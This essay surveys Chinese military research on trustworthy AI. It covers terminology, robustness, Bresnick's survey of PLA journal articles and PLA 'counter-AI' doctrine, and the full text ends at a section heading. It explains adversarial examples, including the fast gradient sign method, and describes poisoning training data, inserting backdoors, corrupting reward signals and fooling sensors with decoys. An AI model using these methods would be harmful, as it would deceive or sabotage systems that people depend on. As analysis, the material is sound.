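# Chinese Military Research on Trustworthy AI: Testing, Robustness and Deception

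## What Chinese defence writers mean by trustworthy AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, is bringing artificial intelligence into reconnaissance, command and weapons. Chinese researchers use the term "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能) for AI that its users can justifiably rely on. They usually divide it into properties that engineers can examine separately, chiefly explainability, robustness, reliability, predictability and controllability. Officers want to know whether their own systems will work when an enemy tries to mislead them, and they can use the same knowledge to mislead the enemy's systems. Chinese researchers publish on both protecting and deceiving AI systems, and foreign analysts read the work for clues to how far the PLA trusts the AI it buys.

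The PLA's interest in trustworthy AI follows from its theory of how war is changing. Chinese strategists divide modern warfare into stages according to the leading technology. Mechanised war relied on engines and armour, while informationized war relies on networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons. In intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), AI does much of the sensing, sorts the data, proposes or makes decisions, and steers unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized war as on the horizon. If the theory is right, a hidden flaw in a model becomes a military weakness, like a gap in an air defence line. An officer who cannot tell when the software is wrong will either ignore it, which wastes the investment, or act on its mistakes.

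### Who publishes

An author's affiliation is a first clue to a text's value as evidence. The Academy of Military Science (AMS) in Beijing is the PLA's leading research institution and reports to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Its staff write on doctrine as well as technology. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha is the PLA's main science and engineering university, and its laboratories run experiments on radar, images and control. The services have their own academies, such as the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an and the Naval Aviation University in Yantai, whose staff teach the officers who will operate the equipment.

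State companies build that equipment. For example, China Electronics Technology Group makes radars and command systems, and the Aviation Industry Corporation of China makes aircraft. Some civilian universities also have defence ties. The best known are the "Seven Sons of National Defence", which belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and include Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology.

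An AMS essay may reflect a debate close to the leadership, but it rarely reflects a decision. A paper from a company's radar institute is closer to actual hardware. A paper from a Beihang computer vision laboratory may have no military purpose at all, even if its test images show aircraft.

### Where the term came from

A common account credits He Jifeng with introducing 可信人工智能 (trustworthy AI) in China, at a Xiangshan Science Conference in 2017. He is a computer scientist at East China Normal University, known for mathematical methods of proving software correct. The Science Conferences are academic meetings, separate from the Xiangshan Forum, an annual gathering of defence officials. The account is plausible, since "trustworthy software" was already an established research topic in China and the idea extends easily to AI.

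Crediting He with the first use of 可信 is reasonable, but it is not established fact. English readers can easily find what looks like an earlier or rival source. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, a survey article, says the 2017 national AI plan called for "trustable and reliable" AI. The Chinese version, *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, has only 可靠性, "reliability", at that point, so the English wording is no evidence that the plan used 可信.

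Officials were slower to adopt the word 可信 (trustworthy). In June 2019 a national expert committee issued eight governance principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则*, whose stated aim was AI that is 安全可靠可控 (safe or secure, reliable, and controllable), a phrase that does not include 可信. The term reached a wide public in July 2021 with the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, and JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. The white paper presented trustworthy AI as a global consensus that industry now had to put into practice, citing the principles that the G20 countries had adopted in 2019 and European and American policy. An American analysis, MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021), called it China's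 first high-profile white paper on the subject.

After that, the phrase came into regular use in civilian administration. CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* treated trustworthiness and safety as areas of AI governance. According to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group*, a standards working group led by a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with deputies from companies such as SenseTime, took on a white paper about standardising trustworthy AI. By April 2026, MIIT and nine other government departments had issued a pilot guideline on ethics review, which Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026) described as a framework for trustworthy AI.

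There is less evidence of how the term entered defence writing. In 2022 China submitted a working paper on lethal autonomous weapons to United Nations talks, which said that acceptable weapons must be capable of use that is 安全、可信、可靠、可控 (safe, trustworthy, reliable and controllable). The paper lists 可信 as one of four requirements, whereas CAICT treats it as the overarching term. A 2024 glossary from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果*, treats the term more fully. It also appeared in English as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Its fourteen-member working group included two NUDT professors and two retired senior colonels who had worked at the PLA's National Defense University.

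The group's entry is headed 可信赖的人工智能, a slightly longer form of 可信人工智能, so a search for the shorter term would miss it. According to the Chinese footnotes, CISS drew on the 2019 governance principles, a 2023 governance initiative and a white paper on large models for the general definition. For explainability, it cited a national standard and the 2021 CAICT white paper. Two attributes rest partly on texts about weapons and war. For traceability, meaning that people can follow a system's data and decisions afterwards, the group cited the 2019 report of the governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. For controllability, it cited the Foreign Ministry's 2021 position paper on regulating military uses of AI. At least in this case, most of the vocabulary moved from civilian governance into defence. However, the glossary was written by scholars and is not binding on any PLA unit.

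### The attributes

The glossary has no separate entry for robustness, so the table bases its definition on *Quality Attributes and Practices of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a Nanjing University study that pooled 34 earlier reviews and found 21 attributes. The other definitions condense those of CISS, and the military cases are illustrations.

| Attribute | Meaning | Military illustration |
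|---|---|---|
| Explainability (可解释性) | The system can show its reasoning in a form that people understand | A target recogniser marks the parts of a radar image that led it to report a missile launcher |
| Robustness (鲁棒性) | The system and its model keep working normally in abnormal conditions | The recogniser still finds the launcher under netting, mud or jamming |
| Reliability (可靠性) | The system consistently does what its designers intended, withstands some attack and has a fallback | A drone that loses satellite navigation holds its fire and flies home |
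| Predictability (可预测性) | People can foresee what the system will do in different conditions | A commander knows beforehand how a group of unmanned boats will react to a fishing vessel |
| Controllability (可控性) | People can direct, supervise, suspend or end what the system does | An operator calls off a loitering munition, which circles before it strikes, after launch |

Chinese sources define these terms in different ways. Li and colleagues separate robustness, which concerns stability under abnormal input, from reliability, which concerns correct behaviour. Under their definitions, a recogniser could be reliable on a test range but fail early in a war because it is not robust. CISS includes resistance to malicious attack in its definitions of both reliability and predictability. In a Chinese defence text, "reliable" AI may therefore mean AI that can withstand enemy attack as well as component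 faults.

Military writing also emphasises different properties from civilian writing. Of the 34 reviews in the Nanjing study, 17 discussed privacy and 13 security, but only three discussed reliability and three robustness. The reviews came from around the world and the count stops in March 2022, but it gives an idea of priorities in the civilian literature when the term "trustworthy AI" was spreading. The CISS glossary includes fairness in its general list of desirable properties but doesn't define it separately, while it defines controllability at length.

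### One word for safety and security

The first word in the official formula, 安全, can mean either safety, which concerns harm that a system does by accident, or security, which concerns harm that somebody does to it or through it. English translators have to choose between the two, and their choices differ. In 2018 Xi Jinping called on officials to ensure AI's 安全, reliability and controllability. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the CAICT white paper, rendered 安全 as "security". The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) used "safety" in its English text of the 2019 principles, which contain the same three words.

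The same Georgetown centre used "security" in the English title of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), by the state standards institute CESI, but wrote "security and safety standards" in the summary. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, chose "safety" for the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. The translation newsletter ChinAI used both words in the title of its *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CISS quotes twice from the same Chinese paper on autonomous weapons, with "safely" in one entry and "secure" in another.

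Technical definitions do not settle whether 安全性 means safety or security. Li and colleagues label it "Security" in English and define it as the degree to which a system withstands illegal manipulation or attack. But they place it under the principle of preventing harm, and when they contrast it with robustness, they describe it as avoiding the harm a disturbance might cause, which is close to what an English-speaking engineer would call safety.

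The word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes it harder to tell why the PLA studies trustworthy AI. A paper on the 安全 of a targeting model may deal with a missile hitting a bus or with an enemy hiding a launcher from the model. A translator who picks one English word has therefore already interpreted the motive for the reader. A better guide is whether an enemy causes the failure described in the paper, and who suffers from it. Chinese engineers also have narrower terms that make the meaning explicit, such as 功能安全 (functional safety) and 网络安全 (cybersecurity). Some work serves both motives whichever term it uses. For example, a recogniser that can identify decoys wastes fewer missiles and hits fewer unintended targets.

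### Adversarial examples

Ordinary testing measures how well a model handles inputs that occur naturally, but an enemy can choose the inputs. The Chinese survey *Security and Privacy Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019) pointed out that most earlier machine learning theory had left this possibility out. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model produce the wrong output.

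Write *x* for the original input, *y* for the correct answer, *f* for the model and *L* for a measure of its error. The attacker looks for a change *d*, no larger than a bound *e* at any point, that makes the error as large as possible:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*), subject to |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*

The bound is there to keep the change so small that a person looking at the picture notices nothing.

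Invisible changes to an image can change a classifier's answer because their effects add up over thousands of pixels. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels consists of 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "tank" and a negative score means "truck". Suppose the weights have an average absolute value of 0.02. The attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. On average, each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2.0. An image of a tank that scored 1.5 now scores −0.5, so the classifier labels it a truck.

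Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less than a deliberate attack, because most of the random shifts cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.02, random shifts of 0.01 up or down typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth of what deliberate shifts would do. A model can therefore easily pass a test on noisy images and still be defenceless against an attacker.

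Over short distances, deep neural networks often behave almost as if they were linear. The gradient, the slope of the error with respect to each pixel, takes the place of the weights. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient once and moves each pixel by *e* in whichever direction raises the error. The method is standard teaching material. Chinese-language course slides from Microsoft present it together with printed images that fool a classifier, stickers that fool an object detector and a hat that defeats face recognition.

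Those last cases are physical adversarial attacks, which are harder to carry out. The attacker cannot edit the file inside an enemy's camera, so the pattern has to exist on a real object and survive changes of angle, distance and light. The bound *e* no longer describes what the attacker may do. Wang (2023), in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, a set of CAICT slides, cited reports that the company RealAI had unlocked 19 mobile phones with specially made glasses. A phone is a convenient target, though, because the face is close to the lens and the attacker can usually try again.

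The method of attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can compute the gradient. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker lacks that access and has two main options. They can submit many trial inputs and observe the outputs, or they can build a substitute model, attack that and hope the attack also works on the real one, which researchers call transferability. An attacker can't run trial inputs through an enemy missile's seeker, so in war the substitute model is usually the more realistic option, and a high success rate against a model the researchers own is weak evidence about one they have never seen. White-box tests are still useful to defending engineers, who own the model and want to know the worst that could happen to it.

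Attackers can tamper with a model's input. Those with access to its training data can also corrupt what it learns (data poisoning) or plant behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears (a backdoor).

### Radar images and target recognition

A large share of the military experiments use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground by day or night and through cloud, while an ordinary camera needs light and a clear view. A SAR on an aircraft or satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes as it moves. A fine image would normally require an impractically long antenna, so SAR combines echoes from many points along the flight path to achieve the same detail.

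A radar image looks different from a photograph. Metal edges and corners appear bright, while smooth surfaces such as water or tarmac appear dark because they reflect the radar pulse away. A grainy pattern of bright and dark points, called speckle, covers the whole image. If a tank turns by a few degrees, its bright points move. People need training to read these images and can easily miss a machine's mistake in one.

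Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and classifies military objects in sensor data. It typically searches a large scene for spots that stand out, discards those that are plainly natural or civilian, and assigns the rest to classes such as a type of tank or ship. ATR roughly corresponds to what CISS calls target identification, in which the AI system determines a target's surroundings, its type and whether it is friend or foe.

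The glossary then adds a more surprising step, target confirmation, in which the AI system checks its own identification and confirms that the target can lawfully be attacked under the laws of war. Under "meaningful human control", the same working group wants people to confirm the target before a strike, though it notes that the phrase is not an official military term. The two entries are compatible if the machine checks first and a person decides afterwards. Human control would then depend heavily on whether the person can judge the machine's work, which is difficult with a SAR image.

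### What open sources leave out

Trial results, failure rates and the software in fielded weapons are secret in China, as they largely are elsewhere. Researchers who want to publish use public datasets and simulated scenes, so published work over-represents problems that can be studied with such data. CISS similarly defines transparency with the condition that it must not harm national interests.

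Authors also censor themselves. A PLA officer gains little by writing that a particular weapon does not work. Complaining in general terms that AI is immature is much less risky, and may even help with the next grant application. A survey of 59 articles by Chinese defence experts, for example, records only what those experts were willing and able to publish.

Many authors may not know what the PLA has in service. Secrecy also applies within the system, so a university researcher without access to a programme may base a pessimistic assessment of "military AI" on the same American papers that everyone else reads. A confident article may just as easily describe a capability that exists only in a slide presentation. A published experiment shows that someone in China could do a certain thing under the stated conditions. Little can be concluded from a lack of publications on a topic, because either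 neglect or classification could explain it.

Limited access and differences in translation also make these writings harder to study. In 2023 CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic journals, cut many foreign subscribers off from part of its collections. Chinese institutions' English versions of their texts can also differ in meaning from the originals. In the Chinese version of the CISS glossary, people must be able to halt an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time (人类可随时中止其运行), while the English version only requires allowing "human intervention at any time".

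## What defence experts say in Chinese journals

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), kept hearing from people in American government and business that China was catching up with the United States in military AI, or had already pulled ahead, and that it cared less about the risks. He asked people why they believed this, but their answers never quite satisfied him, as he recalled on a podcast, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024). So he spent about six months reading what Chinese defence experts write for one another, and published the results as *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024).

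### How Bresnick chose the articles

Bresnick searched the journal database CNKI for articles from January 2020 to December 2022 whose title or abstract paired an AI term with a military one. The AI terms were 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) and 机器学习 (machine learning), and the military terms were 威慑 (deterrence), 战略稳定 (strategic stability) and 武器 (weapon). The search returned about 250 articles. He discarded those that had nothing to do with military AI, read the remaining 130 in full and found 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding it. For each of the 59, he logged the authors' worries, the difficulties they described and the remedies they proposed.

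Members of the PLA or its universities and academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles, staff of defence companies and institutes wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight state no affiliation, two come from companies without clear defence ties and one from a ministry. NUDT is the most common single affiliation. More than three quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

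Bresnick thinks the authors had little reason to mislead their readers, who were mostly other Chinese specialists. He also suspects that censors watch such journals less closely than the mass media. None of his search terms refers to trust, explainability or testing, so the authors brought up those subjects themselves.

### Doubts about the technology

The experts generally favour military AI. They expect it to speed up decisions, make strikes more precise and let drones fight in swarms. Many also see it as a chance to overtake the United States, which most of them think is ahead for now. Two experts from a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's military use of AI was "still in its infancy" compared with other powers, though Bresnick thinks this may be an overstatement.

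Their doubts are about the AI of those years, which they called "weak", meaning that it could handle narrow tasks with clear rules but could not reason about abstract concepts. Bresnick sorts their complaints by attribute, with examples of each. The table condenses his examples, and the last column shows how many different articles his endnotes cite for each attribute. These numbers are minimums, since he was not trying to list every case.

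| Attribute | What the experts write | Articles cited |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Machine learning is a "black box", which makes it hard to trust and risky in nuclear command or early warning | 13 |
| Reliability | Unreliable systems are hard to use in the military and could make war between great powers more likely | 5 |
| Predictability | Neural networks make a weapon's behaviour harder to foresee, so accidents and mistakes become more likely | 5 |
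| Robustness and security | AI is still fragile, and adversarial examples can deceive neural networks | 2 |
| Controllability | People may not be able to control AI fully, so its military use needs restrictions | 2 |
| Bias | Bias is a serious concern, especially in image recognition | 1 |

Explainability gets by far the most attention, and from very different authors. Lawyers raise it when they discuss autonomous weapons, as do Ning Liyue and Hu Shiyou in an article on evaluating a missile seeker's resistance to jamming.

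Few of the examples concern robustness, even though an enemy would attack that attribute. The experts write more about enemies when they discuss networks and sensors. Some fear that intruders could contaminate training data, tamper with algorithms or take over a system. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun cite a 2011 cyberattack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as proof that even the most advanced military is vulnerable. An article on air-to-surface weapons warns that decoys and camouflage could fool Chinese sensors. Other experts in the survey note with satisfaction that China's hypersonic missiles are hard for American radars and satellites to detect.

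To improve network security, the experts recommend "zero-trust" networks, which keep checking every user and device, software that searches for vulnerabilities, and blockchain records that make tampering visible. Bresnick records no comparable recommendations for explainability, only a prediction that it will become a focus of future AI development.

### Too little data

China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has no recent combat data to train weapons on. The experts complain that exercises, the obvious substitute, lack the scale and intensity of real fighting, and that a system trained on them may behave differently in war. Simulations are time-consuming and expensive. Even a war would not quickly provide usable data, because someone would have to label it. In the confusion of battle, nobody may know for certain what a sensor detected, and the enemy may have staged it.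 Zhang Guyue, writing on the law of war, doubts that data could ever give a weapon something like combat experience.

The PLA also makes poor use of the data it has. Two authors from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data is on paper and seldom digitised, which introduces errors and keeps other units from using it. Other authors say the PLA doesn't keep proper track of its data or tell suppliers what exists. On the podcast by McBrien and colleagues, Bresnick gave the example of a unit that has good drone images but doesn't share them with another unit.

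The claim about paper records comes from a single article about naval gunnery. People who work with firing records can reliably describe how the navy keeps them, but they may know much less about record-keeping in an air force radar unit. The complaint about lack of combat experience is easier to accept, because anyone can check it against the history of the past forty years.

The authors propose four remedies. The PLA could collect and manage its data more deliberately. It could hire commercial firms to process the data, as the Dalian authors suggest. Engineers could use methods that need fewer examples, such as transfer learning, in which a model first learns from a related subject where data is plentiful. They could write human expertise into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts that a machine can use alongside its training data.

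### Tests that cannot cover a war

In an article on arms control, Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang argue that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. A hypothetical test plan that varied ten conditions, such as light, weather and jamming, with five levels of each, would have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At a thousand trials a day, running each combination once would take almost 27 years, and an enemy would then look for conditions the plan had not covered.

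The same two authors warn that the tests can be dangerous. Others complain that testing is expensive, or say that China lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons. The Tsinghua authors add that it is hard to measure how intelligent a system is, and that people will not trust a system whose abilities they cannot verify. The lack of standards also causes problems beyond testing. One article describes developers of unmanned vessels as working in "scattered and chaotic conditions", and equipment from different makers may not work together.

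Various authors want test standards for drone swarms and for teams of people and machines, a standard dataset for evaluating AI-guided missiles, better simulations, and dedicated test sites for unmanned equipment. Several say that every supplier should test its own part before the parts are connected, so a drone would have to pass first on its own and then as a member of a swarm. Bresnick notes that the authors described a good test system in more detail than the flaws in the existing one. This was the situation before 2023, and Chinese work on test rules and methods has continued since.

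### Reasons for concern

According to Bresnick, the experts fear that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate wars, kill civilians, attack friendly forces and perform poorly in battle, and that soldiers will not use it.

Escalation is the most common theme. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites think emerging technologies could damage strategic stability, the condition in which neither side has a strong incentive to strike first. If operators lose control of a system, it might cause an incident that the other side mistakes for an attack, and faulty intelligence software might raise a false alarm.

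Bresnick cites fewer articles for the other fears. On civilians, Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting argue that AI cannot make value judgments or tell combatants from non-combatants. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang, who write about military communication networks, fear that operators won't trust a machine's recommendation without an explanation. Bresnick mentions attacks on friendly forces in his summary and findings but does not cite a particular article for them.

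Several of these fears often appear together. Drawing on three articles, Bresnick writes that complex AI weapons will remain "unreliable, fragile, and unstable", and that this will lead to safety risks, miscalculation and uncertain efficacy. His summary covers accidents, escalation and combat performance, but because it combines the three articles, any one author may not have held all three concerns. His conclusions likewise mention the outbreak of war, civilian deaths and soldiers leaving the equipment unused within a few lines.

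Even a general who cared only about winning would have reason to worry about most of this list. He would not want his weapons to hit his own troops, sit idle or fail in battle, and he would fear an unplanned war because China would suffer in it too. Concern for civilians is the clearest sign of another motive, but it is one of the concerns with the least evidence.

### How far the survey can be trusted

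Bresnick counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. This is reasonable when a recommendation is specific. An author who urges the navy to digitise its records, for example, probably knows that some are still on paper. It is less convincing when an author calls for drone swarm test standards, because every military that wants swarms needs them and academics in every country often end articles with recommendations. The findings on testing depend more on this rule than the findings on data, where some authors describe actual failings.

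The search terms may also have favoured worried authors. The endnotes to Bresnick's table of trust concerns cite 18 different articles. Judging by their titles, six are about law or arms control and five are about nuclear weapons or strategic stability. Only four deal with particular equipment. Two concern American military AI, and one is a general article on the limits of the technology. So 11 of the 18 come from fields that focus on risk, where people who see no danger in military AI have little reason to write about it.

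In the published list of search terms, the Chinese given for "nuclear weapons" is 威慑, "deterrence", repeated from another entry. If Bresnick searched for the Chinese as printed, he probably missed few papers, because the Chinese for nuclear weapons, 核武器, contains 武器, "weapons", which he did search for together with "artificial intelligence".

Some of the worries may also be American rather than Chinese. Zeng Zilin's article, which Bresnick cites for five of the table's 20 entries, more than any other source, is about the US military's adoption of AI. Both entries on robustness cite it, and their only other source is the Tsinghua article, which supports just one of them. The warning about adversarial examples could therefore be a Chinese summary of an American debate. One reviewer of Bresnick's study had a similar suspicion about an author who warned that cyberattacks could escalate into war,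 a danger that Chinese analysts rarely discuss. But Zeng promises lessons for China in his title, so he presumably thought the PLA would face similar problems.

Bresnick writes of "many" experts but does not say how many raised each concern, and his findings draw little on the 71 articles that did not discuss obstacles. He does establish that such doubts exist within China's defence community and that state-controlled journals print them.

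### Articles since the arrival of large language models

The articles Bresnick reviewed end in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, so they barely cover large language models. These models introduced a new problem, hallucination, in which they produce fluent but false statements.

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) described the models' hallucinations as serious and said their output was too unreliable to use directly for military intelligence. Two of the researchers work at AMS institutes, and the article appeared in *National Defense Technology*, the journal that appears most often in Bresnick's survey. To address the problem, the team further trained LLaMA-13B, an open model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 military dialogues. They called the result ChatBIT and reported that it beat another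 open model, Vicuna-13B, on four measures.

Those measures, Bleu and three versions of Rouge, count how many words or word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. The paper identifies a problem of trust, but these measures are a poor check on whether an answer is true. If the reference gives a missile's range as 300 kilometres and the model answers 3,000, the two answers may differ only in that number and score as nearly identical.

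Sun Bolin, a more senior expert, is a major general and AMS researcher born in 1936 who once headed the academy's institute of military operations research. Sun (2026) writes in *Artificial intelligence technology, a powerful weapon for strengthening the military* that large models for military command have not yet made a substantive breakthrough. He warns of hallucinations, hacking and leaks, and of the ethical and legal problems of automated killing, and he insists that people still come first. But most of the article promotes AI for uses from planning to logistics, and he also wants China to develop weapons and tactics against enemy AI.

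Sun's rank makes the article interesting, but a newspaper reader would learn little from it. Of its 41 references, 13 are to articles in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, and others concern orthodontics and prostate scans. The first reference is the Nanjing University review of trustworthy AI described earlier. Sun cites it in a general sentence about using AI in command and never discusses trustworthiness by name. The article is better evidence of what a general can comfortably say in print than of how well the PLA's systems work.

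The broadest recent survey, by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, is *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, which reviewed more than 100 journal and press articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Chinese writers still complained about data, especially for underwater operations and air combat. They also worried about backdoors, hallucinations and mistakes so unlike human ones that officers might overlook them. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found similar admissions about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation in a review of more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles.

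The RAND survey focuses more on the people who use AI than Bresnick's does. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that a model cannot take responsibility, so officers have to ask it the right questions, understand its limits and decide in advance who is accountable. Other writers warn of "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the AI selects. Bresnick's experts mostly feared that officers would trust AI too little, though at least one article also warned of overreliance. Too much trust is a natural worry once AI can write a persuasive staff paper.

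Engineers have meanwhile tried to reduce distrust by making AI decisions easier to understand. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* that a drone's learned tactics are hard to understand and trust. Their method finds the key moments in a drone's flight and estimates how much each piece of information contributed to its decision, so that the pilot flying with it can follow its reasons. Researchers from Southeast University and a national laboratory in Nanjing state a similar aim, enhancing trust between people and AI, in the subtitle of *Interpreting Decision-Making Behavior in AI-Piloted Aircraft in Aerial Combat Scenarios* (2025).

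In *Optimizing Air Defense and Missile Defense Strategies with Explainable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yang and Huang (2025) list unexplainable decisions among the reasons existing methods struggle to meet combat needs. In these papers, explainability is a way to get people to use AI and to improve its performance in combat.

The two surveys differ most on escalation. It was the most common fear in Bresnick's survey, but Wang and colleagues found little discussion of it or of losing control of AI. They quote Shi Haiming and other NUDT authors, who warn that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. The warning is a criticism of the United States, so it isn't evidence of how much these authors trust Chinese systems.

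The choice of journals could explain the difference just as well as a decline in Chinese experts' concern about escalation. Bresnick searched for "strategic stability" by name, while the RAND researchers chose 16 journals that deal mostly with engineering, and *National Defense Technology* is not among them. They relied on abstracts or summaries when they could not get the full text online, and an abstract often leaves out risks that an author discusses later. The RAND researchers suggest that PLA researchers may lack interest in the subject, may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or may leave it to civilians.

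### Does China care?

CSET's summary of Bresnick's study cites the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence as an example of the view he disputes. He often heard a version in which China will cut corners on testing because it feels it has to catch up. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* makes a similar argument. It rejects the idea that Beijing wants to reduce the risks of military AI and says "the opposite is true", because China is using AI, including Meta's Llama models, to strengthen its military.

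That argument fails as stated, because a military can want AI badly and still worry about whether it works. Zhang and colleagues built their system, based on a Llama model, because they did not trust the output of existing ones.

A better argument for the American view is that nobody has shown that these experts influence decisions. Bresnick does not claim that they do, and he found that they wanted China to keep developing military AI despite their worries. On the podcast by McBrien and colleagues, he called it "believable" that Chinese officials had shown little interest in AI risks in talks with the Americans, perhaps because they did not want to limit their country's options.

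Official statements do not settle the matter either. In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said that all relevant weapons must remain under human control. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), he was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He risked nothing by sounding responsible in that setting. An engineer who tells colleagues that their training data is poor has less to gain, so the journal articles are better evidence than the press conference.

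Bresnick's evidence shows that some people in China's defence establishment care whether military AI can be trusted. Journal articles can't show whether the PLA would delay a weapon because its AI had not passed adequate tests, but the PLA's own requirements might. Some of those requirements appear in the thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 that Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined in *China's Military AI Wish List*.

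## What the military press says about deceiving enemy AI

The experts in Bresnick's survey wrote mainly about weaknesses in AI that China might field. Contributors to PLA Daily also discuss exploiting the same weaknesses to defeat an enemy. They call this counter-AI warfare (反人工智能作战), meaning operations that target an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power.

Singer and Graham (2025) described the idea of deceiving enemy AI in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, published on the American news site Defense One. They took the basic scheme from a May 2025 article in a PLA Daily series on intelligentized warfare. They don't name the article or its authors, but it is almost certainly 关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战 ("Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare"), by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, on page 7 of the 20 May issue. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) discuss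 this article and six other PLA Daily articles from that month on data in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

Kang and Li have in mind an enemy that relies heavily on AI, such as the United States. Lyle Goldstein, who directs Brown University's China initiative, made a similar connection in the South China Morning Post's *How China’s military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025). He thought the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan to use masses of drones against an attack on Taiwan had been wake-up calls for the PLA.

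### Data, algorithms and computing power

Attacks on data corrupt what an enemy's AI learns or sees. Singer and Graham summarize the methods as feeding in junk data, slipping corrupted examples into the data and changing how vehicles appear to sensors. Coatings and emitters can make one vehicle match another's radar, heat and visual profile, and even its engine vibration.

Poisoning training data requires getting into the enemy's files or guessing which public sources the enemy collects, while a decoy only has to be in view of the enemy's sensors. Militaries make poisoning easier when they mix their own sensor data with commercial and public material. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that more data makes a decision-support system more useful but also more exposed. It describes an American case, apparently not involving sabotage, in which an AI system led analysts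 to believe that a Chinese merchant ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship.

Attacks on algorithms, such as adversarial examples, exploit the way a model reaches its answers. Singer and Graham also mention logic tricks, and attacks that break a model's "reward" signal so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. A reward is the score that some AI programs learn to maximise during training. Most models stop learning before anyone fields them, so an enemy would usually have no reward signal to corrupt and would have to interfere with the training or look for behaviour that the reward produced. For example, a search drone that was rewarded for finding new contacts might keep chasing decoys while the real launcher sat still. Other PLA commentators want planners to probe how enemy algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide drone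 swarms, and manoeuvre in ways the models did not meet in training.

The PLA writers distinguish "hard kill" from "soft kill" attacks on computing power. Hard kill means physical or cyber strikes on data centres and communication links, while soft kill means flooding the area with electromagnetic noise so that the enemy's computers waste capacity processing it. Suppose a command post can assess 1,000 sensor contacts a minute and normally receives 600. If false signals add 900 a minute, the backlog grows by 500 a minute. After ten minutes, 5,000 contacts are waiting and a new one has to wait five minutes, during which a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves more than three kilometres. Assessing urgent contacts first would help, unless the false ones also look urgent.

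PLA researchers use the term "soft kill" more broadly in a 2024 study that Singer and Graham cite without naming. The soft-kill techniques they list include data pollution, "reversal", backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks, all of which target data or models. "Reversal" probably means working backwards from a model's outputs to its training data or design.

A search for this study might turn up Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai's *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向* (2024), on offence and defence in intelligentized warfare, in the journal *National Defense Technology*, but that is probably a different work. Tong and Huang work at an engineering institute in Chongqing, and their abstract discusses attack and defence in general terms without mentioning any of the four techniques.

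### Why strike all three together

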